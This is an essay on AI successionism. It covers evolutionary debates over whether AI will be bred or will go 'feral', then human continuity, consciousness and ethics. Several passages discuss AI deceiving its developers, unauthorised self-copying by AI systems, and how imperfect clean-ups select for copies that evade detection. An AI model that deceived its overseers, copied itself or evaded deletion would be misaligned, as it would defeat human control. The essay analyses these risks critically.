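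Competition does not always make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because regulators set standards and passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. AI failures can be harder to notice than plane crashes, because a customer may never find out that an AI has misled them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has many more uses than aeroplanes or nuclear reactors and that its workings are harder to understand. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though they note that some breeders produced poisonous potatoes.

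A clever AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them, but Boudry and Friederich object that this deception can't explain how selfishness evolved, because the AI would already have to be selfish. A Darwinian explanation would require AIs to become slightly more selfish over many generations without anyone correcting them. This answers Hendrycks but offers little reassurance, since an AI could become deceptive during training without any such history. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and that an army could breed AIs to kill.

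Boudry and Friederich call AIs that reproduce without human control "feral". They agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous if AIs copied themselves, varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal *PNAS* that this danger may be close. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith wrote the standard book on major transitions. In a major transition, either units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit, as when single cells formed animals, or heredity takes a new form.

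The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* describes two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, success means whatever helps a system multiply in an open environment, and human control gradually weakens. It suggests that evolvable AI could change what evolves and what it is made of, and so begin a "Life 2.0".

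Computer scientists have studied small ecosystems of this kind in isolation. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes one of the three researchers' examples, Tierra, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites, though nobody had programmed the organisms to exploit each other.

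These organisms were not intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. An AI might therefore become dangerous well before it matched human abilities, just by multiplying and using up resources that people need.

The institute also warns that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose a self-copying program has a million copies, and 100 of them carry a change that makes them harder to find. A clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the altered ones. The altered copies' share rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, then to about 20 per cent after a second clean-up and about 93 per cent after a third. If the survivors then multiply, the same clean-up will work far less well.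 Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

AI could also evolve much faster than bacteria, because systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design rather than wait for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other species, though an AI might predict which abilities it needed and search for the code. Boudry and Friederich say such foresight makes the process less Darwinian. The two points are compatible because design adds to the transmission term in the Price equation, so it can speed up change while reducing the share that comes from selection.

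Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers have selected for milk, wool and bigger ears of corn, which don't help a cow or a maize plant escape, but AI companies select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. They overlook the dogs that breeders selected for obedience, but the difference they identify is important, because no breeder ever tried to make an animal cleverer than its owner.

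Boudry replied that intelligence doesn't come with a wish to escape. Chess programs, for example, have far surpassed human players and are no harder to control than before. This example is too narrow to give his claim much support, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that writes and runs code can act on the computers that control it.

Boudry had a better answer to the objection that nobody controls AI centrally. Hobbyists, companies and criminals can all modify models whose weights are public, and the three researchers thought this looked more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replied that thousands of farmers produced the old varieties of crops without a central plan. People who modify AI with different aims are still breeding it, and they might produce a variety of AIs instead of one selfish kind. If some of them select for addictiveness, as tobacco companies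 did with cigarettes, the harm comes from human greed.

The two sides also disagreed about how close an ecosystem scenario is. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, uses a language model to rewrite programs from a stored collection, tests the new versions and keeps the promising ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry saw this as a step towards open evolution. Boudry replied that the researchers remained the breeders because they had chosen the tests, which were sets of coding problems.

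*PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's criticism, "Domesticated, not feral", and a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argued that it would be wrong to wait for certainty before taking precautions when some experts think society could collapse. They added that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers increasingly judge AI systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters.

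Behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. The company might then release the model, which would fail about 100 times in 100 million uses. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged only by behaviour. But a company can release the same flawed model to millions of people in a day, while a dangerous puppy is only one animal.

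Müller and colleagues also warned that deception could give AI systems power over people, and with it opportunities to reproduce. They noted that some AI systems have already copied themselves without permission, but accepted that this was not yet a result of evolution. Boudry answered that a deceptive language model has no interests of its own to serve. A moth's camouflage serves its genes because moths with better camouflage leave more offspring, but he saw no such connection between a model's lies and how much it reproduces. He acknowledged that a model that only imitates deception could still do harm.

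The sharpest exchange was over a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic. The April paper had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus's lineage had evolved in wild animals for an immensely long time, whereas AI has never lived in the wild. Müller and colleagues replied that he had missed their point, which was that people had known how new diseases reach humans, could have regulated those routes more strictly, and should not make the same mistake with AI. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes.

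Even if AIs went feral, Boudry would expect a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions an awkward exception in early humans, who were cleverer than the many large animals they drove to extinction. He thinks obedient AIs would protect us from feral ones, but this assumes that the obedient ones stay obedient. Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports the three researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

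### Humans and AI as one individual

Szathmáry fears a transition in which AI replaces or dominates humans. In September 2025, Paul Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg described another possibility in *PNAS*, that humans and AI might become parts of a single evolutionary individual. Bownds (2025) reproduces the opening of their article in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI that has spread through a society's institutions and works as a unified system. It has no offspring, but it learns from people and changes how they live.

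The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes early signs of this. AI influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what they learn. People train AI systems, which then change people's behaviour, and many people come to rely on them for memory and decisions. In time, humans might provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

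Rainey and Hochberg compare this with the origin of complex cells, when one microbe took up permanent residence within another. Those microbes had separate ancestors, whereas AI comes from humans. Rainey therefore asked in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* whether a major transition could begin with something a lineage had itself produced.

Most things a lineage produces remain part of it or depend on it. A duplicated gene stays in the genome, and a language needs speakers. Transmissible cancers are an exception. These tumours, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, spread from animal to animal as living cells. Each began in one animal's body and has become a separate Darwinian population that evolves as a parasite.

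An AI that escaped and multiplied would be a little like such a cancer. But a cancer cell inherits the ability to divide, whereas a program can copy itself only onto computers that someone has built and powered. Rainey also describes a less hostile outcome. In experiments with microbes, mutants that exploited simple groups of cells could become part of how those groups reproduced, giving rise to new groups much as eggs and sperm give rise to new animals.

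Rainey considers three ways in which AI might become part of human evolution. In one, AI systems last a long time and change the conditions in which people evolve, but only the humans reproduce. He calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks it roughly describes today's large language models. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, which is closer to Lamarck's idea that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives than to Darwin's theory.

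In another scenario, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form partnerships with humans. Each side would have its own interests, so the partnership would need ways to prevent cheating, as biological partnerships do.

In the last possibility, each child would receive an AI system based on the ones their parents had used, so the AI would not need to copy itself. Rainey first suggested this in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, where he called such transitions "imminently realizable". If families with one kind of AI raised three children on average and other families raised two, and the children kept their parents' kind, that combination of human and AI would spread, and selection would be acting on the pair. But a human generation lasts 25 years or more, and hardly anyone uses software that old. Children would probably have to inherit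 their parents' data and settings, moved repeatedly to newer systems.

Companies might make the change sooner than families. Firms vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that if an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new site and hire new staff to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent. Competition could then favour the combinations of AI and staff that reproduced most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's instructions.

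The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey wanted to set out how biologists could recognise such a transition if it happened. He does not predict that it will. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human and an AI could evolve as a unit without thinking as one. To think as one, they would need shared memories of events that both could use and correct, and Shi finds no evidence that any human and AI have reached that point.

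### How far the comparison goes

The table compares AI development with two familiar kinds of evolution and with the case that worries all these researchers.

| | Wild bacteria | Bred dogs | AI models today | AI reproducing without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What determines which variants multiply | Their surroundings | Breeders' choices | Companies' and users' choices | Their surroundings, including attempts to delete them |
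| Main source of new variants | Mutation and gene swapping | Mutation and new combinations of genes | Engineers' changes | Copying errors or the AI's own changes |
| Traits that tend to spread | Those that help bacteria multiply | Those that breeders like | Those that buyers like or fail to notice | Those that help the AI multiply |

Variation, inheritance and unequal copying all exist in AI development now, so selection acts on AI models. But people do most of the selecting, and redesign probably produces most of the improvement. The process is much closer to breeding and engineering than to the evolution that produced humans. Parasites, arms races and the evolution of resistance to human control would become likely only if AI systems reproduced outside our control for many generations.

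A third possibility is that intelligent AIs will design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich point out that the AIs would then be planning their own development, which is neither domestication nor blind selection. Richard Sutton hopes for this future, in which design takes over from replication. If he is right, digital minds would owe their existence to natural selection, but a different process would make them.

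None of the biologists in this debate treats a major transition as a goal of evolution. Their theory explains how new individuals arise, but not whether they should. Hochberg is the least worried, calling a merger with AI "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" because earlier transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life. But in each of those transitions, the parts that formed the new individual lost much of their independence, and Rainey sees no reason why humans would keep control just because they started the process.

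Even someone who cared only about AIs would have reason to avoid an evolutionary contest. Hendrycks, who rejects the idea that AI is our rightful heir, points out that natural selection doesn't work for the good of a species. It has given animals claws, armour and poison, which often burden them heavily and give none of them a lasting advantage. AIs that evolved this way could spend their existence fighting one another.

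## In what sense digital minds could continue the human line

A language or a religion can pass to people unrelated to those who began it. Similarly, digital minds might carry on something human even if engineers, not natural selection, produce them. Larry Page called digital life a "natural" next step, which suggests a closer connection, but it isn't obvious what "natural" adds.

### What "natural" can mean

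In his 1874 essay *Nature*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished two main meanings of the word. In the broad sense, nature is everything that exists or happens, together with its causes. A ship floats for the same reasons as a tree that the wind has blown into the water, and a steam engine works because steam expands. People can only move things to places where natural forces act on them. In this sense, Mill wrote, "everything which is artificial is natural". Digital minds would therefore be natural, but so would a worldwide ban on building them, so calling digital minds natural is true but doesn't distinguish them from anything else.

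Mill's narrower meaning of "natural" covers only what happens without deliberate human action, such as the growth of a wild rose. Engineers build computers on purpose, so the claim that digital minds are natural is false in this sense. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether people will create digital minds deliberately or as by-products of other work. Even an unintended digital mind would probably not count as natural, because smog is also an unintended by-product and few people would call it natural.

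People also use "natural" as praise, but Mill denied that this gave the word another meaning. If it did, "follow nature" would only mean "do what you ought to do". People who give this advice think facts about nature show us what we ought to do, so they still need one of the factual meanings. The broad meaning can't guide anybody, because a person who swallows poison obeys the laws of nature as fully as one who eats dinner. The narrow meaning would count against everything we do, since the point of acting is to change what would otherwise happen.

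Page's defenders could try a meaning between Mill's two, in which anything an evolved animal makes is natural. Beavers and humans both evolved, so it seems arbitrary to call a beaver's dam natural but not a human's computer. But this meaning also covers nerve gas and contraceptives, so it is almost as uninformative as Mill's broad one. We could limit it to things that selection shaped an animal to make. That would include dams, because beavers that built good ones raised more young, but exclude digital minds, because no human ancestor left more children by building one. Even if computers are like dams, they are natural tools rather than natural heirs, because a dam only shelters the young beavers that continue the line.

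The boundary between natural and artificial is blurred. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a slime mould, a giant single cell that spreads out in search of food. Inside a maze, its network of tubes settles into short routes between the pieces of food. The experimenters built the maze, but its walls contain no information about the best route. The paper calls the result hybrid cognition. If naturalness comes in degrees, calling digital minds natural or unnatural doesn't settle whether they would continue the human line. It is more useful to ask what would pass from humans to them.

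### Five kinds of continuity

Machines could continue humanity in at least five ways:

- Causal continuity means that the machines would not exist if humans had not existed.
- Continuity by descent means that an unbroken chain of reproduction links the machines to humans, as it links people to their great-grandparents.
- Continuity of information and culture means that memories, languages or knowledge pass from humans to the machines.
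- Continuity of mental functions means that the machines take over human abilities such as remembering, planning and imagining.
- Continuity of values means that the machines care about what humans care about because humans passed it on.

Resemblance alone is not continuity, since aliens might plan, remember and love their children much as we do without carrying on anything of ours. The table applies the five kinds to three sorts of machine, and for now leaves out whether any of them is conscious.

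| Kind of continuity | Emulated human brain | AI trained on human text | AI that learns without human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By descent | Only if copying a brain counts as reproduction | No | No |
| Information and culture | Yes, one person's share | Yes, much of what people have written | Very little |
| Mental functions | Yes, if the emulation is accurate | Some | Few, if any |
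| Values | Probably, at first | Partly, and hard to check | Only what its makers build in |

Causal continuity holds in every case, but it requires so little that plastic waste, which could arise only through humans, also has it. In *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reproduces the opening of a newspaper profile of him, which recalls a 1966 novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén. The novel's narrator, a historian in the distant future and probably a computer, counts the appearance of humans among the really important events in history because computers could arise only through them. Musk's phrase "biological bootloader", in the post that Torres reproduces, suggests the same weak connection, since a bootloader doesn't have to pass on anything of itself.

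An emulated brain has the strongest claim to continuity. It would have the memories of the person it was copied from, including her language and whatever she had learned from other people. A successful emulation would also keep her mental functions. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expects emulations to have the same basic values as their human sources, though he thinks these values could soon lead to different preferences. A person who values her own survival might, as an emulation, come to care more about emulations than about people with bodies. Engineers might also alter her values after switching the emulation on. It is doubtful that an emulation counts as a descendant, because a scan copies an existing adult and no one is born. And one emulation would carry only the part of human culture that one person knew.

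An AI trained on human text takes in more of human culture than any person could, but it doesn't take in anyone's memories as that person had them, and it misses what people never wrote down. It has no human parent in the biological sense. Samuel Butler argued that machines could reproduce with people's help, as clover does with the help of bees, but the resulting line of descent would be a line of machines.

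How many human mental functions such an AI shares depends partly on what counts as a mental function. Solé and colleagues treat cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, which comes in degrees. A language model has some cognition by that standard, but so does a cell that moves towards food, so meeting the standard does not make the model especially similar to humans. Others think cognition requires particular features, such as a nervous system or the ability to handle symbols. A language model did acquire some specific abilities from people's writing, such as telling a story or following an argument, but this does not establish whether it performs them in anything like the way a brain does.

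An AI's values are harder still to establish. Human writing describes almost everything people have cared about, including cruelty and conquest. An AI can learn what people value without valuing it, as a historian can explain a religion without believing in it. Developers then train the AI towards the values they prefer, but as Chalmers points out, they can choose only where it starts, how it learns and which actions to reward.

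AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, is a small example of an AI that learns without human data. According to *The Problem*, it went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any human. People did invent Go and define what counts as winning. The program can look ahead and judge a position, as human players do, but it didn't learn this from them. If a more general AI taught itself to remember and plan in a simulated world, those abilities would be a case of convergence with ours, like the intelligence of octopuses. Its values would come from whatever reward its designers chose. Chalmers warns that an AI which valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence would probably not leave room for humans in the long run.

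Values also have to survive each time AIs build new AIs. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing them on intact, their chance of surviving 20 generations would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Chalmers suggests that a well-meaning AI might fail to pass them on if an emergency forced it to create a powerful successor before it had time to get the successor's values right. He also raises the possibility, which he traces to Kant, that some values are more rational than others. If so, a very intelligent AI might reject ours in favour of better ones, and continuity of values would end without anything having gone wrong.

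### Consciousness as a separate condition

A machine could have all five kinds of continuity and still feel nothing. It might store a woman's memories, reason as she did and protect what she loved, but if it had no experience of doing so, it would be an elaborate record of a human mind rather than a digital mind.

Chalmers argues that an accurate emulation would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices that replace a person's neurons one at a time, each responding to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The person behaves as before and keeps saying they are conscious. If the finished artificial brain had no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement. It could have disappeared all at once, but then replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have made the difference between full experience and none. Or it could have faded, so that at some stage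 the person saw only black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the experience would stay.

The argument is good if such exact replacements are possible. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when patients with certain brain injuries deny that they are blind, but those patients' brains are malfunctioning and the partly artificial brain would not be. The argument doesn't apply to the other two kinds of machine, because neither a language model nor AlphaGo Zero copies the organisation of a brain.

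In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how likely digital minds are. Eighteen of them studied digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, seven were professional forecasters and four claimed no particular expertise. The survey counted only minds that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median probability that such minds are possible in principle was 90 per cent, and the median probability that anyone will ever create one was 73 per cent. The median probability that one will be created was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

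Some respondents doubted that digital minds are possible. They said that consciousness might require living tissue or might not consist in computation, and that future theories might rule out digital minds for reasons nobody has thought of yet. Others doubted that anyone would create a digital mind, because doing so might be difficult or might require research that companies have no commercial reason to do. One suggestion was that AI systems acquire their abilities in a different order from animals, so they could lack structures that consciousness needs. Governments might also forbid digital minds, and people might decide against creating them for ethical reasons. When respondents explained the dates they gave, the obstacle they mentioned most often was a catastrophe occurring before digital minds were created.

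The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50 per cent among those who studied digital minds and those who worked on AI, 35 per cent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to prove much, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the overall figures. AI has advanced a great deal since early 2025. This matters more for estimates of when digital minds might arrive than for doubts about whether they are possible in principle, because a machine can become far more capable without giving us any better evidence that it feels something.

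### Alexander's test for a successor

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander thought he could side with either Page or Musk, depending on what the future machines were like. He imagined one future in which AIs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we couldn't understand and remember humans fondly. In another, a machine that feels nothing kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He asked which human traits a successor would have to keep for the result to resemble the first future.

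He puts consciousness first among the traits he wants in a successor, because losing it permanently might be a total loss. Any intelligence great enough to outcompete us may be conscious, or consciousness may arise from only a few ways of processing information. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that AIs have nothing like them. He would also want a successor to consist of separate individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, but a large group of copies might work more like a hive than a nation.

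Alexander expects some forms of curiosity to appear in any capable AI. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because physics would help it make them. Art is less certain to appear. If people make art largely to impress one another, machines that aren't individuals in our sense might have no motive to make it, and he suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Training an AI ruthlessly for a single goal could remove all of this. Today's models write songs on request, but that doesn't show whether they would write any unprompted.

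Alexander is most confident that humans and AIs will not merge by default. Surgeons could have implanted swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wanted them to. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. People do accept pacemakers and cochlear implants, which weakens the point about swords. Solé and colleagues also argue that a hybrid doesn't need physical attachment, because a person and a language model that keep learning from each other can form a closely linked pair while remaining distinct. But if Alexander is right about chess and other work goes the same way, such pairs will not keep up with AIs for long.

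Alexander would object to a successor that took over by force, even if it had every trait on the list. He compares it to an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He thinks the aliens' plan would show that they were less superior than they believed, however advanced they were.

His test is for traits that make a successor worth having, not for continuity with humans. Curious, artistic and peaceful aliens could pass it without continuing anything human, while an unconscious emulation of a novelist would fail it even though it continued a good deal of her. So anyone who says that digital minds should succeed us because they are our continuation has to show both that they carry on something human and that they have those traits.

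### Becoming digital or giving way to machines

In October 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the term "AI successionism" hides a division among people who want posthumans to take over. Successionists want engineers to build autonomous AIs that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Others want to become digital themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed up with Nectome to have his brain digitised after death. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits, but that they also carry risks. In Tech Policy Press, Torres criticised Peter Thiel's similar wish for people to change their whole bodies.

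Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" because in both futures something else would replace our biological species. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes belonging to this movement and sharing its beliefs from 2009 to 2019. Torres therefore knows the movement from the inside but, like most people who have left a movement, is probably not its most neutral judge.

The word "continuation" fits what would-be uploaders want much better than what successionists want. Torres says that uploading would transform our lineage, whereas autonomous AIs would be unrelated to it. But an uploaded brain would not be anyone's biological offspring either. It would continue humans through its memories, mental functions and values. Torres compares autonomous AIs to an invasive species, which carries nothing over from the animals it displaces. That comparison suits an AI that learned without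 human data better than one trained on human text, which carries over a great deal.

An upload might continue the human line and still not give the person who paid for it the survival they wanted. Chalmers compares an upload to a perfect identical twin, who would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as he does. If someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin lived on.

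People who reject Torres's grouping can reply that becoming digital is not extinction. Whether they are right depends on what we are. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, compares two answers. Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism. On their view no digital being could be one of us, so humanity would have died out in a world containing only uploads, as Torres says. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, plans and character carry over. If a computer can support such a mind, a person could become digital and go on existing.

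Sauchelli supports the reply by imagining that environmental damage turned our descendants into a new species that still spoke some of our languages and appreciated our culture. He suspects that at least some people who debate the risk of human extinction would not regard this as our extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord explicitly counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns disagrees and defines humanity partly by having a human body. Sauchelli finds her reasons unpersuasive, but he doubts that today's kinds of AI could be "some of us", because he isn't convinced that a digital system can have our kind of consciousness.

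The psychological approach creates a problem for people who oppose successionism but want to upload themselves. If having the right sort of mind is enough to be one of us, an autonomous AI with such a mind might qualify too, even though it was never a human being. To exclude it, they would have to add the requirement that the mind began as a particular person's mind.

They can also reply that they don't want anyone to die out. Torres calls this the coexistence view, in which people may become posthuman and ordinary humans carry on beside them. Torres finds it totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted. This worry is serious, but it is a prediction about what posthumans would do. People today protect many animals that are no use to them, though they have also wiped out many others. Someone who hopes for coexistence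 may be naive about the result, but that doesn't mean they favour extinction.

### What children inherit

Moravec, Minsky and Sutton all describe intelligent machines as our children. A child gets half its DNA from each parent, and the share from any one ancestor halves on average with each generation. After ten generations, a single line of descent passes on about a tenth of one per cent. But nearly all human DNA is the same in everyone, so even a distant descendant has a human body and brain, feels hunger and fear, and needs other people. Children inherit none of their parents' memories or knowledge and have to learn what they know, often from people other than their parents.

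An emulated brain is a poor match for a child because it would have too much in common with the person it was copied from. It would remember that person's childhood and might think of their spouse as its own. An AI trained on human text has much of what children learn but almost nothing of what they are born with. For example, it can describe hunger well but has no stomach. An AI that learned without human data would resemble a child only in that people had created it.

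Sutton says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring. People can choose how much each kind of continuity matters to them, but not which kinds a particular AI has. Sutton could reply that adoptive parents are real parents, so descent isn't essential, but an adopted baby already has a human brain that is ready to form attachments and learn a language. Nobody has to train a toddler to mind being left alone. Patel's hope of giving AI sound values is therefore harder to fulfil than the comparison with parenting suggests, because developers would have to instil much of what parents can take for granted.

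The comparison also makes succession look more necessary than it is. Parents grow old and die, so a family can last only through its younger members. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, and human children already continue it.

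## Whether we should welcome what comes next

Larry Page reportedly called digital life a "natural and desirable" next step. Even if digital minds did continue humanity in some important sense, we would still need a separate argument that they were desirable.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality would reason about what is the case and then, without warning, begin to say what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses something new, he thought they should explain how they got it from premises that didn't contain it.

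The argument "Machines will succeed us, so we ought to welcome them" is missing a premise. It would be valid if we added that we ought to welcome whatever succeeds us, but that is a moral claim, and hardly anyone would accept it after seeing what it implies. It implies, for example, that if a plague killed everyone and left rats as the cleverest animals, we ought to welcome the rats.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, attacked this kind of premise in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people because "fittest" sounds like "best", when in nature it means only best suited to the conditions. If our hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley accepted that evolution had produced our moral feelings, but it had also produced our immoral ones, so a murderer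 follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that societies make moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it.

This conclusion goes further than Huxley's argument supports. If nature gives no moral guidance, doing the opposite of what it does is no better a rule than copying it. Huxley also conceded in a note that social life is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, much as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine.

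G. E. Moore gave the mistake its usual name, the naturalistic fallacy. He meant the error of treating "good" as if it meant some other property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. His main example in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), was the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer argued that cooperative conduct is more evolved than warlike conduct, then wrote as if he had shown that it is better.

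Moore admitted that Spencer was not consistent about this, since elsewhere Spencer said that more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. Moore replied that producing more life, even pleasant life, is not the same as producing more pleasure. A trillion minds whose lives were each worth a thousandth of a good human life would together be worth a billion good human lives, far fewer than the number of people alive today. Anyone who wants intelligence to spread to the stars therefore has to say what the lives there would be like.

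Moore thought evolution could be relevant to ethics. Someone could judge the products of evolution by an independent standard and conclude that most changes had been improvements. But that conclusion would rest on the standard, and a good record would not guarantee that the next change was also an improvement. Moore also allowed that evolution can help people find out what is possible and how to achieve it. He denied only that the direction of evolution is a reason to go that way. He added that the progress Spencer admired was "a temporary accident" rather than a law of nature, since the same laws could produce decline in other conditions.

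### An evolutionary reply

Some philosophers think facts about evolution can justify moral conclusions. The historian of science Robert Richards, in *Justification Through Biological Faith* (1986), compares moral reasoning with logic. People infer that the street is wet from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained". A rule of logic permits this inference, and philosophers defend the rule partly by showing that it gives results we already have good reason to accept.

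Richards thinks natural selection gave humans a similar rule for practical reasoning, because groups whose members helped one another did better. The rule lets us infer "I ought to do it" from "this act benefits the community", so someone who sees a child drowning can validly conclude that they ought to try to save the child. To anyone who questions the rule, Richards replies that humans are fundamentally creatures that evolved to care for their community, and that a thing that is fundamentally of a certain kind ought to act accordingly.

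The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that evolution also explains murderous impulses. Richards answered that those impulses came from different selection pressures, and that the motives he calls moral can't produce immoral acts. His answer separates the two kinds of motive, but it doesn't show why we should act on one and resist the other. Selection produced both, so it can't be the reason to prefer one. His second argument doesn't help either, because a creature with both impulses could be "fundamentally" aggressive as easily as fundamentally kind.

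One of Richards's examples makes the problem worse. He says an Inca priest who sacrificed a girl every year acted morally if he sincerely meant to help his community. Most people would say the priest meant well but did something terrible. To say so, they need a standard other than the motives evolution gave him.

Even if Richards is right, his rule gives little support to succession. It requires people to look after their community, and he leaves it to each culture to decide who belongs. A community that included digital minds would have reason to treat them well, but the rule wouldn't require the human members to make way for them. Another evolutionary view, which Richards attributes to the philosopher Michael Ruse, is that moral rules have no justification. On that view, we would have no duty to welcome our successors or to resist them.

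### Whether a cosmic purpose would bind us

Moore objects to people who treat a trend as a command. Someone might answer that the trend has a purpose, and that humans exist to build superintelligence. Evolutionary biology does not support this idea, but it is worth asking what would follow if it were true.

Thomas Nagel considered a similar case in his essay "The Absurd" (1971), in which we learn that other creatures bred humans for food. This would give humanity a purpose, but he thought it would not give our lives meaning. We still wouldn't know why those creatures' lives mattered. And although our role would make our lives meaningful to them, it is unclear how it would make our lives meaningful to us.

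Nagel admitted that serving God is usually thought to be different, because believers hope to share in God's glory, while a chicken doesn't share in the glory of coq au vin. Elon Musk's description of humans as a "biological bootloader" gives us a role closer to the chicken's. Serving the machines might give meaning to the lives of some people who understood the machines' purpose and judged it good, but only because of that judgement. Anyone who thought it worthless could still reject it. Similarly, if physicists discovered that a designer had made the universe to produce black holes, that wouldn't give anyone a duty to make more of them.

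Four decades later, Nagel argued in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that nature may have purposes after all. Micah Lott (2014) reconstructs the argument in *Explaining Value*. Nagel assumes that the universe is intelligible, so its important features have explanations and are not just lucky accidents. He also thinks a list of physical causes can leave something unexplained. If someone enters 3 + 5 on a calculator and it shows 8, the movement of electrons explains why that shape appeared on the screen. But to explain why the calculator gave the right answer, we also have to mention the rule it follows and the designer who built it to do so.

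Nagel believes that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. As far as we know, value appeared with life, since even a bacterium, unlike a rock, can do well or badly. He finds it unsatisfying that Darwinian theory makes value a side effect, and suggests instead that "there is life because life is a necessary condition of value". He thinks nature itself may tend to produce things that matter, though he is an atheist and doesn't think anyone intended this.

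Lott doubts that believing in real values commits anyone to this history. One of his examples is cell division, which is reproduction in an amoeba but part of maintaining the body in a human. We can't tell which from the chemistry alone, and have to know what sort of creature we are looking at and how its parts work together. So biologists may need to think about functions to recognise life at all. But this doesn't explain how amoebas and humans came to exist, and Darwin's explanation of that could still be right.

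*Mind and Cosmos* is about whether nature has purposes, while the example in "The Absurd" is about whether another being's purpose would give our lives meaning. Nagel can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. His later theory also wouldn't help successionists much. If nature tends to produce value in many forms, a successor would fulfil that tendency only if its existence were valuable, and we would have to judge that in the same way as before. A tendency towards many forms of value also wouldn't obviously require an existing form to disappear.

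### What follows if succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton's four premises are meant to show that succession will happen. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that succession is good. Everyone alive today will die, but few people think that makes every death welcome. Timing also matters even when the outcome is certain, which is why people who know they will die still take precautions against dying sooner.

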